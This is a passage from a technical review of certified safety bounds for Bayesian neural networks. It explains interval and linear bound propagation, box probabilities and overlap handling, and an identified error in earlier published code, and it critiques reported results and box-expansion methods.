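The random draws serve only to choose where to place the boxes. The bound would still be valid if an analyst placed them by hand, changed $\gamma$ halfway through or stopped when the bound looked high enough, whereas such choices would invalidate a statistical estimate.

### Interval propagation with uncertain weights

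Step 3 has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, a weight $W$ in $[W^L, W^U]$ and a value $z$ in $[z^L, z^U]$ from the previous layer. For a fixed $z$, the product $Wz$ is linear in $W$, so its extremes occur at the ends of the weight interval. The same argument applies to $z$. The smallest and largest products therefore lie among the four corners:

$$\begin{aligned}
t^L &= \min\{W^L z^L,\; W^L z^U,\; W^U z^L,\; W^U z^U\}, \\
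t^U &= \max\{W^L z^L,\; W^L z^U,\; W^U z^L,\; W^U z^U\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each unit adds these limits over its incoming connections and then adds the limits on its bias:

$$\zeta_i^L = \sum_j t_{ij}^L + b_i^L, \qquad \zeta_i^U = \sum_j t_{ij}^U + b_i^U.$$

ReLU and most other common activation functions never decrease, so the limits after activation are $\sigma(\zeta_i^L)$ and $\sigma(\zeta_i^U)$. The procedure starts with the intervals that make up $T$ and repeats these steps for each layer.

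In the two-weight network, the box $[-1, 1] \times [0, 1]$ contains the weights with $w_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $w_2 \in [0, 1]$. Multiplying the endpoints of the ranges of $w_1$ and $x$ gives 1, $-1$, $-1$ and 1, so $w_1 x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The inner ReLU maps this interval to $[0, 1]$, and multiplying by $w_2$ gives $[0, 1]$ again. The output never exceeds 1, so every weight vector in the box is safe.

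For a linear specification $Cy + d \ge 0$, the check takes the worst end of each output interval in every row:

$$\sum_j \min\big(C_{ij}\, y_j^L,\; C_{ij}\, y_j^U\big) + d_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every row } i.$$

Wicker and colleagues improve on this by combining the rows of $C$ with the last layer's weights before multiplying by the hidden values. Suppose one hidden value lies in $[1, 2]$, its weight to the correct class in $[2.9, 3.1]$ and its weight to a rival in $[1.9, 2.1]$. Bounding the two scores separately gives the correct class at least 2.9 and the rival at most 4.2, so the lead could be as low as $-1.3$. But both scores use the same hidden value, so the lead is that value times the difference between the two weights. The hidden value is at least 1 and the difference is at least 0.8, so the lead is at least 0.8 and the specification holds.

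Hidden layers cause the same kind of loss, and combining the last layer with $C$ does not remove it. Suppose an input $x \in [0, 1]$ feeds two hidden units through weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each in $[0.9, 1.1]$, and the network outputs the first unit minus the second. The true output is $(w_1 - w_2)x$, which lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Interval propagation bounds each unit separately by $[0, 1.1]$, without accounting for their shared input, so it returns $[-1.1, 1.1]$.

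### Linear propagation and McCormick's inequalities

Linear propagation keeps more of this information because it bounds each unit's value below and above with two linear functions of the input and the weights instead of two numbers.

The product $Wz$ is not linear when both factors vary, so the method replaces it with linear limits known as McCormick's inequalities. They follow from the signs of two products:

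$$(W - W^L)(z - z^L) \ge 0, \qquad (W^U - W)(z - z^L) \ge 0.$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

$$\begin{aligned}
Wz &\ge W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L, \\
Wz &\le W^U z + W z^L - W^U z^L.
\end{aligned}$$

Both right-hand sides are linear in $W$ and $z$. In the first layer, $z$ is the input $x$, so adding the inequalities gives each unit a lower and an upper linear function of $x$ and the weights. The minimum and maximum of these functions over $T$ and the weight box are easy to find, because the sign of each variable's coefficient determines which end of its interval the variable takes.

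The result is an interval for the value that enters the activation function. On that interval, two straight lines enclose the activation:

$$\alpha^L \zeta + \beta^L \;\le\; \sigma(\zeta) \;\le\; \alpha^U \zeta + \beta^U.$$

For ReLU on an interval $[a, b]$ with $a < 0 < b$, the upper line joins $(a, 0)$ to $(b, b)$, and the lower line can be the constant 0. Substituting the unit's linear bounds into these lines gives linear bounds on the activated value. McCormick's inequalities then extend these bounds to the next layer, with the lower and upper functions swapping wherever a coefficient is negative. After the last layer, the bounds on the output are linear in the input and in all the weights.

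In the example with two hidden units, McCormick's inequalities bound each unit between $0.9x$ and $1.1x$. The output is then at most $1.1x - 0.9x = 0.2x$ and at least $-0.2x$. Linear propagation recovers the exact range $[-0.2, 0.2]$ because both units' limits are still written in terms of the same $x$.

Wicker and colleagues say that linear propagation usually gives tighter bounds, and the word "usually" is necessary. Consider the first product in the two-weight network, with $w_1$ and $x$ both in $[-1, 1]$. The inequalities above give

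$$-x - w_1 - 1 \;\le\; w_1 x \;\le\; x - w_1 + 1,$$

whose extremes are $-3$ and 3, whereas the four-corner rule gives the exact limits $-1$ and 1. The loose limits carry through to the output, so linear propagation on its own fails to prove that the box $[-1, 1] \times [0, 1]$ is safe. An analyst can avoid this by running both methods and keeping the tighter limits at each unit. McCormick's full set of inequalities also includes a second lower and a second upper limit, based on $z^U$, and using all four would recover the exact range here.

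For $K$ hidden layers and a largest weight matrix of size $n \times m$, the 2020 paper gives the computation per box as $O(Knm)$ for interval propagation and $O(K^2nm)$ for linear propagation. Processing 10,500 draws took 136 seconds with intervals and 723 seconds with linear functions in its vertical collision-avoidance experiment. That network had one hidden layer, so $K^2 = K$, and the roughly fivefold difference reflects extra work per layer that the formulas omit.

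### The probability of one box

If the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, the probability of a box with sides $[l_j, u_j]$ is

$$\Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in B) = \prod_{j} \frac{1}{2} \left[ \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - l_j}{s_j\sqrt{2}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - u_j}{s_j\sqrt{2}}\right) \right], \qquad \operatorname{erf}(t) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_0^t e^{-r^2}\, dr.$$

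This equals the earlier product of differences of $\Phi$, since $\Phi(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt{2})\big)$ and $\operatorname{erf}(-t) = -\operatorname{erf}(t)$. The box $[-1, 1] \times [0, 1]$ under standard Gaussians has probability $0.683 \times 0.341 = 0.233$. With thousands of weights, the product can become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the 2020 code adds the logarithms of the factors instead.

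The calculation needs one factor per weight. Wicker and colleagues (2023) give the total running time as the time for this calculation multiplied by the time for propagation. But the two steps run one after the other, so their times add, and propagation dominates or matches the total in a fully connected network.

Using a different weight distribution $q$ changes only the probability calculation, because whether a box lies in $H$ does not depend on $q$. If the weights are independent but not Gaussian, each factor becomes the probability of one interval under that weight's own distribution. Correlated Gaussian weights have no such product formula, so Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of the boxes by Monte Carlo. The boxes are still proven safe, but the bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ then holds only with some level of confidence.

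Counting random draws that land inside safe boxes also cannot give a better bound than testing the draws directly. Any draw inside a safe box is safe, and interval propagation applied to that draw alone would prove it, since narrower weight intervals never give wider output limits. The boxes can still save time, because checking whether a draw lies in one may take less computation than verifying the draw.

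For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the 2023 paper sets the margin to zero, so each box shrinks to a single network on the list. The lower bound is then the share of listed networks that bound propagation proves safe. In the collision-avoidance study, computing the bounds took 0.073 seconds on average, compared with 0.544 seconds for the Gaussian distribution. The paper attributes the difference to overlaps, which single points do not have.

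### Covering part of the two-weight region

With $T = [-1, 1]$ and standard Gaussian weights, the two-weight network has $P_{\text{safe}} \approx 0.896$. As an analyst adds safe boxes, the lower bound can approach this value.

| Safe region added | Its probability | Lower bound so far |
|---|---|---|
| the half-plane $w_2 \le 0$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $[-1, 1] \times [0, 1]$ | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| $[-0.5, 0.5] \times [1, 2]$ | 0.052 | 0.785 |
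| $[-2, -1] \times [0, 0.5]$ and $[1, 2] \times [0, 0.5]$ | 0.052 | 0.837 |

The half-plane, where the output is always zero, is a box with infinite sides. A program that handles only finite boxes can use $[-4, 4] \times [-4, 0]$ instead and lose very little probability, since that box has probability 0.4999. The other boxes touch the half-plane and each other only along edges, which have probability zero, so the probabilities of all the boxes can be added without correction.

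Each box above the axis has a corner on one of the curves $|w_1| w_2 = 1$, so it can extend to larger $|w_1|$ only if its top is lowered. The remaining 0.058 lies between the boxes and the curves, including the strips where one weight is large and the other small. Adding boxes would keep raising the bound, but a finite number cannot fill a region with a curved boundary. In this network, interval propagation gives the exact largest output for any box, so the whole shortfall comes from the choice of boxes. In larger networks, loose output limits add to the shortfall, and Wicker and colleagues note that the bounds need not converge to $P_{\text{safe}}$ even with infinitely many draws.

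### Overlapping boxes

Boxes around random draws often overlap, and adding their probabilities then counts some weights twice. Consider two safe boxes in the two-weight network:

$$A = [-0.5, 0.5] \times [0, 2], \qquad B = [-2, 2] \times [0, 0.5].$$

Each of the two boxes has probability 0.183. They overlap in the rectangle $[-0.5, 0.5] \times [0, 0.5]$, which has probability 0.073, so their union has probability $0.183 + 0.183 - 0.073 \approx 0.292$.

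For more boxes, inclusion–exclusion continues this pattern by adding the probabilities of the single boxes, subtracting those of the intersections of pairs, adding those of the intersections of triples, and so on. Any intersection of boxes is either empty or another box. For each weight, the new box's lower limit is the largest of the original lower limits, and its upper limit is the smallest of the original upper limits. The error-function formula therefore applies to every term. But $M$ boxes can produce $2^M - 1$ terms, which is impractical for more than a few dozen overlapping boxes.

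Stopping early still gives valid limits, known as the Bonferroni inequalities. If $M_1$ is the sum of the probabilities of the boxes and $M_2$ is the sum over the intersections of all pairs, then

$$M_1 - M_2 \;\le\; \Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_M) \;\le\; M_1.$$

A certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ requires the left-hand side. Wicker and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023, but their printed version has the signs reversed, so its simplest upper limit is $-M_1$, which is negative. They also describe each term as a disjoint union of boxes when it should be an intersection.

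The lower limit can be useless when the boxes overlap heavily. Four identical boxes of probability $m$ have $M_1 = 4m$ and $M_2 = 6m$, so the limit is $-2m$ although the union has probability $m$. The most probable single box would give a better bound. Computing the overlap probabilities for all pairs also takes time. If all 10,500 boxes in the 2020 collision-avoidance experiment had passed the check, there would have been about 55 million pairs, each requiring a product with one factor per weight.

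Another option is to cut the union into boxes that do not overlap. In the example, the part of $A$ outside $B$ is the box $[-0.5, 0.5] \times [0.5, 2]$, apart from an edge of probability zero. Adding its probability, 0.109, to that of $B$ gives 0.292 again. With $n$ weights, removing one box from another can leave up to $2n$ pieces, so repeated cutting soon becomes impractical too.

### The error in the 2020 code

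The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes. The accompanying text describes this only as proceeding "iteratively over each dimension", without explaining how the result stays inside the safe set. Replacing $A$ and $B$ with the smallest box that contains both would be wrong, because that box, $[-2, 2] \times [0, 2]$, includes the weights $(2, 2)$, for which the output reaches 4.

Batten and colleagues found that the published code makes an error of this kind. For each weight separately, it collects the intervals from all accepted boxes, merges those that overlap and computes the probability of the merged set. It then multiplies these probabilities across the weights. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of the interval for weight $j$ in box $i$, and the intervals for each weight do not overlap, the correct and faulty calculations are

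$$\text{correct: } \sum_{i} \prod_{j} p_{ij}, \qquad \text{faulty: } \prod_{j} \sum_{i} p_{ij}.$$

The faulty product includes every combination of intervals in which each weight's interval comes from any one of the boxes. With two boxes and $n$ weights there are $2^n$ combinations, and the algorithm has proved only two of them safe. The faulty value is never lower than the probability of the union, because the combinations include the original boxes.

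For $A$ and $B$, the merged interval for $w_1$ is $[-2, 2]$, with probability 0.954, and the merged interval for $w_2$ is $[0, 2]$, with probability 0.477. The product of these probabilities is 0.456, compared with the correct 0.292. Even all the safe weights with $w_2 > 0$ together have probability only 0.396. If the half-plane $w_2 \le 0$ is added to the calculation, the merged intervals cover every value of $w_1$ and every $w_2$ up to 2. The supposed lower bound is then 0.977, above the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.896.

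The error grows with the number of weights. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent Gaussian weights and the algorithm accepts 100 boxes around random draws, each extending one standard deviation in every direction. Each box has probability at most $0.683^{1000}$, so their union has probability below $10^{-163}$. But the merged intervals cover almost all of each weight's distribution, so the faulty calculation gives about 0.35.

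Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to check that part of the code without suggesting it contained an error, and both found the same error. Batten and colleagues consider the 2020 method correct but the published values large overestimates. The reported bounds for the vertical collision-avoidance rules, which range from 0.970 to 0.9999, are therefore not certified. The collision-avoidance network has 7,177 weights and biases, so even a single box centred on the mean would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations in every direction to have probability 0.97.

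The error undermines the paper's observation that more draws give tighter bounds, because it also makes the faulty figure rise as draws accumulate. It does not affect the running times or the proofs that individual boxes are safe.

### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

The same principle works for the set $K$ of unsafe weights. If non-overlapping boxes $K_1, \dots, K_R$ contain only unsafe weights, then

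$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{R} \Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in K_i).$$

Wicker and colleagues added this bound in 2023. A weight vector is unsafe if its network fails at even one input in $T$, so a proof that a box is unsafe needs only one input in $T$ at which every network in the box gives a forbidden output.

The algorithm draws a weight vector, runs a gradient attack on the corresponding network to find an input $x'$ in $T$ that is likely to violate the specification, and builds a box around the weights. It then bounds the network's output at $x'$ over all weights in the box. If every output within these bounds lies outside $S$, the box is unsafe. For a linear specification, it is enough that one row of $Cy + d$ is negative throughout the bounds.

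The attack needs no guarantee, because any input in $T$ gives a valid test. A poorly chosen input only makes the algorithm miss some unsafe boxes. Fixing the input also removes one source of looseness, because only the weights vary. If the networks in a box are all unsafe but fail at different inputs, no single $x'$ will prove the box unsafe, and the analyst would have to split it.

In the two-weight network, every weight vector with $w_1 \ge 1$ and $w_2 > 1$ fails at $x = 1$. This region has probability 0.025, and its mirror image with $w_1 \le -1$ fails at $x = -1$. Excluding both regions gives an upper bound of 0.950 on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The regions with $|w_1| \ge 2$ and $0.5 < w_2 \le 1$, and those with $0.5 \le |w_1| < 1$ and $w_2 > 2$, are also unsafe and lower the bound to 0.936. The safe boxes in the table give a lower bound of 0.837, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is certain to lie between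 0.837 and 0.936.

If boxes of unsafe weights overlap, counting the shared weights twice would make the upper bound too low, so the analyst again needs a lower limit on the probability of the boxes' union.

### Inconsistent figures in the later study

The 2023 paper comes with a new code repository. The correction by Batten and colleagues covers only the earlier repository, so it does not settle whether the new code combines boxes correctly. Figures in the 2023 paper raise doubts that it does.

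The paper reports using five draws and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations for its horizontal collision-avoidance study. The network has four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, so it has 1,255 weights and biases. A Gaussian weight lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9876, the highest for any interval of that width. A single box therefore has a probability of at most $0.9876^{1255} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and five boxes together have at most $8 \times 10^{-7}$. The paper gives the number of parameters as about 5,000, which would make these bounds even smaller.

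Five boxes of this size could not raise a lower bound above 0.000001 or bring an upper bound below 0.999999, so they cannot have produced the lower bounds above 0.98 and upper bounds below 0.05 that Wicker and colleagues report for most of the input boxes. Nor can they have produced the reported average gap of 0.08 between the bounds on the averaged prediction, since nearly all of the weight distribution would lie outside the five boxes.

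The stated settings and the reported results cannot both be right. The experiments may have used wider boxes than the paper says, since a single centred box reaches probability 0.98 at about 4.3 standard deviations. The 2020 merging error alone would not explain the results, because with five boxes of the stated size it would give only about 0.1. The study's percentages remain unconfirmed until someone reproduces it. One could test the new code directly by giving it the boxes $A$ and $B$ and checking whether it returns 0.292 or 0.456.

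## How much of the safe probability the boxes capture

A certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that the weights fall inside boxes that a verifier has proved safe. In the two-weight network, a few boxes captured 0.837 of the 0.896 safe probability. With thousands of weights, a box that looks wide along every axis can contain almost none of the weight distribution's probability.

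### The effect of dimension

A Gaussian weight lies within $\lambda$ standard deviations of its mean with probability $2\Phi(\lambda) - 1$. If $n$ weights are independent, a box that extends $\lambda$ standard deviations either side of every mean has probability

$$\big(2\Phi(\lambda) - 1\big)^n.$$

For $\lambda = 3$, the box has probability 0.9973 with one weight but only about 0.067 with 1,000 weights. Batten and colleagues, who give this example, put the latter figure below 0.08. No other box of the same width has a higher probability.

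Solving for the half-width that gives a centred box a probability of 0.9 yields

$$\lambda = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + 0.9^{1/n}}{2}\right).$$

| Number of weights | Probability of a box of 3 standard deviations | Half-width needed for probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.973 | 2.6 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | about $10^{-117}$ | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-1174}$ | 5.3 |

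The box width needed to capture most of the probability grows slowly with the number of weights, but a slightly narrower box can capture much less. The digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units has 101,770 weights and biases. For this network, a centred box has probability 0.0016 if it extends four standard deviations either side of the mean in every dimension, 0.50 at four and a half, and 0.94 at five.

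Boxes centered on random draws have to be wider still. The probability of such a box is the chance that a second draw lands within the half-width of the first in every weight. In each weight, the difference between two draws has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single draw, so the half-width has to grow by about the same factor. For a probability of 0.9, the half-width must be roughly 5.5 standard deviations for 1,000 weights and 7.5 for a million.

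Adding more boxes doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 weights and a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations, each box has probability at most $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so reaching a total probability of 0.9 takes at least 240,000 boxes. With 100,000 weights, it takes more than $10^{542}$. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues wrote that the number of draws has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons, but Batten and colleagues point out that for boxes of fixed width it grows exponentially with the number of weights.

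### Why wide boxes are hard to prove safe

One very wide box could capture more of the safe probability, but the verifier would have to prove its corners safe too, even though it is extremely improbable that every weight takes an extreme value at the same time.

The linear neuron with 100 inputs equal to 1, weight means of 0.01 and an output limit of 2 shows how large this loss can be. Let each weight have standard deviation $s$. At the worst corner of a centred box, the output is $1 + 100\lambda s$, so the box is safe only if $\lambda \le 0.01/s$. But the random errors of independent weights partly cancel, so the output's standard deviation is only $10s$. The limit is therefore $0.1/s$ output standard deviations above the mean, which is ten times the largest safe $\lambda$.

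A one-sided box captures more of the safe probability. All the inputs are positive, so lowering a weight never raises the output, and the box can extend to minus infinity. Its probability is $\Phi(0.01/s)^{100}$, the highest of any single safe box.

| Standard deviation of each weight | True probability of failure | Lower bound, centred box | Lower bound, one-sided box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.023 | $10^{-80}$ | $2 \times 10^{-24}$ |
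| 0.005 | $3 \times 10^{-89}$ | 0.0095 | 0.10 |
| 0.0025 | below $10^{-349}$ | 0.994 | 0.997 |

In the first row, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.977 and the best box certifies practically none of it. Raising the bound to 0.9 would take more than $4 \times 10^{23}$ boxes. In this example, one box gives a useful bound only when the weight distribution is so narrow that the true chance of failure is negligible. The method therefore works here only when randomness in the weights hardly matters.

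In an appendix on limitations, Batten and colleagues give two reasons why large networks are difficult. Higher dimension makes single large boxes more important and multiple boxes less useful, and bound propagation gets looser as networks grow. They suggest that tighter verification could alleviate both problems. Tighter verification would help with hidden layers but not with the linear neuron, where interval propagation already gives the exact output range and all the loss comes from the box's shape.

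Hidden layers also loosen the bounds, because interval propagation multiplies the uncertainty in the incoming values by the sum of the absolute weights. If 100 active units feed each unit in the next layer through weights of average absolute value 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.1 in each incoming value becomes 0.5 after one layer and 2.5 after two, even with the weights fixed. Widening the weight box adds more uncertainty at every layer.

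### Growing a box until the proof fails

The 2020 algorithm uses the same box size for every image. Boxes small enough to prove safe for a hard image capture almost none of the safe probability for an easy one, where larger boxes could be proved safe. Batten and colleagues replace the fixed size with a search.

Pure iterative expansion (PIE) draws a weight vector $w$ and first tries to prove that the box extending $\lambda s_j$ on either side of each $w_j$ is safe. If the proof succeeds, it tries half-widths of $2\lambda s_j$, then $3\lambda s_j$, and so on. When a proof fails, it keeps the last box proved safe and draws another weight vector.

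Gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE) also decides which sides of the box to extend further. For a specification with one row $C$, let $g_j$ be the derivative of $C f_w(x^*)$ with respect to weight $j$, where $x^*$ is the central input. A positive $g_j$ means that raising the weight increases the margin, at least locally. With a scaling factor $\rho > 0$, the method sets

$$v_j^+ = \begin{cases} (1+\rho)\lambda s_j & \text{if } g_j \ge 0, \\ \lambda s_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad
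v_j^- = \begin{cases} (1+\rho)\lambda s_j & \text{if } g_j \le 0, \\ \lambda s_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and at step $k$ tests the box with sides $[w_j - k v_j^-,\; w_j + k v_j^+]$. If $g_j = 0$, as for a weight that feeds an inactive unit, both sides grow faster.

The two-weight network with $T = \{1\}$, outputs limited to 1 and standard Gaussian weights shows the difference. For the draw $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the fixed box has probability 0.0056, while the sixth box under PIE has probability 0.182. The output is 0.9 at the sixth box's upper corner, $(0.9, 1.0)$. The seventh box fails because the output reaches 1.1.

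For GIE, the margin at this draw is $1 - w_1 w_2$, which decreases as either weight increases, so the lower sides grow faster. With $\rho = 1$, the sixth box is $[-0.9, 0.9] \times [-0.8, 1.0]$. It has the same upper corner as before, but its probability is 0.398.

The gradient is evaluated at only one input and one weight vector. If $T$ is $[-1, 1]$, the central input is 0 and the output there is 0 for all weights, so the gradient is zero and GIE extends every side equally. A misleading gradient can waste proof attempts but cannot produce a false certificate.

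### What is proved about the two methods

Batten and colleagues state that, for the same draws, both methods give bounds at least as high as those from fixed boxes and never above $P_{\text{safe}}$. PIE's bound is at least as high because its first test is the fixed-box test, so for every box the fixed method keeps, PIE keeps that box or a larger one around the same draw.

They describe the proof for GIE as similar, but the claim can fail because GIE's first box is larger than the fixed one. In the same two-weight network, take the draw $(-0.1, 1.5)$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$. The fixed box is $[-0.6, 0.4] \times [1, 2]$, where the output is at most 0.8, so the fixed method keeps it and certifies a probability of 0.052. The hidden unit is inactive at the draw, so both gradients are zero and GIE's first box is $[-1.1, 0.9] \times [0.5, 2.5]$. The output there can reach 2.25, so the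 box fails verification and GIE keeps nothing from this draw. Testing the fixed box first would restore the guarantee.

Batten and colleagues note that GIE need not beat PIE, because a large $\rho$ can push the box into unsafe weights. Their proposition also compares the methods for the same number of draws, although expansion uses several propagation calls per draw and the fixed method uses one. The fixed method could try more draws in the same computing time, so only an experiment can settle which is better in practice. The proposition also doesn't limit how far any of the bounds falls below $P_{\text{safe}}$.

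### Results under an equal budget

For their experiments, Batten and colleagues corrected the 2020 code and gave all three methods the same number of linear-propagation calls per image. They tuned the size of the fixed boxes by grid search, since a poor choice gives trivially small bounds. Computing the gradients for GIE increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.3%.

The table shows the mean certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. Each MNIST network's name gives its number of hidden layers and units per layer. The perturbation is the size of the input set around each image.

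| Network | Weights and biases | Perturbation | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1x128 | 101,770 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST 1x256 | 203,530 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| MNIST 1x512 | 407,050 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST 2x256 | 269,322 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST 2x512 | 669,706 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST 2x1024 | 1,863,690 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
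| MNIST 2x50 | 42,310 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST 2x150 | 141,910 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | – | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Expansion clearly helps the networks with one hidden layer. Batten and colleagues say their bounds are often more than double the earlier ones, which is true for three of the nine networks. In the abstract, they describe the bounds as "up to 40% tighter", but the largest gain in the table is 32.4 percentage points and the largest ratio of new to earlier bound is 3.7.

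The perturbations are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the input set for a perturbation of 0.001 contains no other 8-bit image. The perturbation for networks with one hidden layer is 25 times as large as for most networks with two, so comparing their rows does not isolate the effect of depth.

On CIFAR-10, only the last three layers have uncertain weights. The perturbation is zero, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of sampled networks that classify the original image correctly. Running each sampled network once on the image tests this exactly, so sampling would estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ accurately with little computation. The network's accuracy is 72%, which suggests that the certified 35.6% leaves out much of the safe probability.

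The result for 2x1024 means only that no method proved any appreciable part of the weight distribution safe.

The image samples are also small. Batten and colleagues average over 50 MNIST images when they study the scaling factor, and every accuracy in the main comparison is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with a sample of 50 there too. If most images score close to 0 or 1, the standard error of a mean over 50 images is about 7 percentage points. The differences between methods are more reliable than the means, because all the methods are tested on the same images.

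Batten and colleagues estimated the remaining gap by drawing 50 weight vectors per image and testing each with interval propagation. For most networks, the certified bound was still below the fraction of samples that passed, but they show the gap only in a chart, without values. With 50 draws, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 0.19 per image at 95% confidence. Interval propagation also fails to prove some safe networks safe, so the true gap may be larger than the chart shows.

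### The effect of narrow distributions

The first six MNIST networks in the table come from the 2020 study, and their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001. A box that extends five standard deviations from the mean lets each weight move by only about 0.00005. If the pixel values of an image add up to 100, the value entering a hidden unit changes by at most about 0.005. These networks are almost deterministic, so a box can cover nearly the whole distribution while the verifier does little more than check one fixed network.

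For 1x256, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. The fixed-box means for these six networks are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each of 50 images had a bound of almost exactly 0 or 1. A mean of 26.0% therefore seems to mean that about 13 of the 50 images were fully certified, rather than that a typical image had a bound of 0.26.

Dimension also contributes to this pattern. With 203,530 weights, a centred box has a probability between 0.001 and 0.999 only if its half-width is between about 4.1 and 5.9 standard deviations. The bound can therefore jump from almost 0 to almost 1 even if the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ is in between. This fits Batten and colleagues' iteration counts on MNIST, where PIE needed eight steps before its bound was meaningful and reached its highest value by step 13.

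Near this threshold, small changes to a box can greatly change the certified bound. On one CIFAR-10 image, the bound was 36.5% without gradient guidance and 97.8% with a scaling factor of 0.2. The convolutional network had more intermediate results than 1x256, with 31.4% of correctly classified images between 0.1% and 99.9%. The best scaling factor varied between networks, so GIE still needs some tuning.

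Batten and colleagues trained the 2x50 and 2x150 networks themselves, with standard deviations of about 0.001, a hundred times those of the older networks. A higher certified bound does not by itself show that a network is more robust. At a perturbation of 0.001, the older, narrower 2x256 has a bound of 74.0%, compared with 56.4% for 2x150. But under a gradient attack with a perturbation of 0.05, 2x256 had an accuracy of 16%, compared with 54% for 2x150. These results do not contradict each other, because the perturbations differ, but part of 2x256's higher bound may come from its narrower distribution being easier to cover with boxes.

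### Earlier figures

The 2020 results looked much stronger. For the two vertical collision avoidance rules that require a particular advisory, Wicker and colleagues reported lower bounds of 0.974 and 0.970 with interval propagation, and 0.980 and 0.987 with linear propagation. Both methods gave 0.9999 for the two rules that forbid an advisory. On 100 MNIST images, they reported bounds above 0.9 for more than half with the 2x256 network, and a mean bound within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled weight vectors with the 2x512 network.

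All these figures came from the code that combines overlapping boxes incorrectly, so they are only of historical interest. The statement about 2x256 may still be true, since the corrected fixed-box mean of 72.0% would also put well over half of the images near 1. The statement about 2x512 is harder to defend, because corrected fixed boxes certify only 22.0% on average.

The dimension calculation rules out another 2023 result besides the collision-avoidance percentages. In an experiment on concrete strength, Wicker and colleagues reported that they could typically certify $P_{\text{safe}} > 0.7$ for input changes of up to about 0.03. The network has eight inputs and 100 hidden units, so it has about 1,000 weights and biases. They used ten boxes with a margin of two standard deviations, which together have a probability of at most $6 \times 10^{-20}$.

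The experiment on the traffic-sign network with 471,000 parameters used three boxes with a margin of three standard deviations. If all the parameters are uncertain, each box has a probability of at most about $10^{-553}$, and the reported lower bound of 0.81 on the averaged prediction cannot follow from those settings, because a lower bound built from boxes cannot exceed their total probability.

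### Work since 2024

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no certified values of $P_{\text{safe}}$ for Bayesian networks that supersede those of Batten and colleagues. The search was not exhaustive, so newer results may exist.

*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a different quantity, the average of the worst outcomes (such as the worst 25%), by sampling both inputs and weights. Its guarantees hold with a chosen confidence and depend on a distribution over inputs, so they do not cover every input in $T$. The stated error bound also weakens quickly as the number of outputs grows. For ten class probabilities, one of its terms contains $N^{-1/10}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, and bringing that term below 1 would take more than $10^{23}$ samples.

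*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a probability of safety. Its method divides a region into pieces, proves some safe and others unsafe, and keeps splitting the undecided ones until the two bounds are as close as the user requires. The theorem concerns the safe probability of a deep neural network, with no mention of uncertain weights.

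The same kind of splitting would in principle tighten the bounds for a Bayesian network. Wicker and colleagues mentioned this option in 2023 but expected it to increase computing time sharply. Splitting the range of every weight in the 1x128 network just once would produce $2^{101{,}770}$ boxes, so a practical version could split only a very small number of weights.

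## Restricting a network to its safe weights

A certified set of safe weights can be used to restrict a network as well as to bound $P_{\text{safe}}$. If a system draws its weights only from that set, every network it uses satisfies the specification.

### Conditioning on a certified set

Let $A$ be a certified subset of $H$ with positive probability $q(A)$. The restricted distribution keeps the shape of $q$ inside $A$ and is zero elsewhere:

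$$q_A(w) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_A(w)\, q(w)}{q(A)}.$$

The probability of safety under $q_A$ is exactly 1, a value that an untruncated Gaussian can almost never reach.

Rejection sampling draws from $q_A$ without any new machinery. The system draws $w$ from $q$, keeps it if it lies in $A$, and otherwise tries again. For any $B \subseteq A$, the first accepted vector lies in $B$ with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \big(1 - q(A)\big)^k\, q(B) = \frac{q(B)}{q(A)},$$

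as the restricted density requires. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q(A)$, so the acceptance rate equals the lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ that $A$ certifies. In the two-weight network with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the box $[-1, 1] \times [0, 1]$ accepts 23% of draws, and the whole of $H$ would accept 90%.

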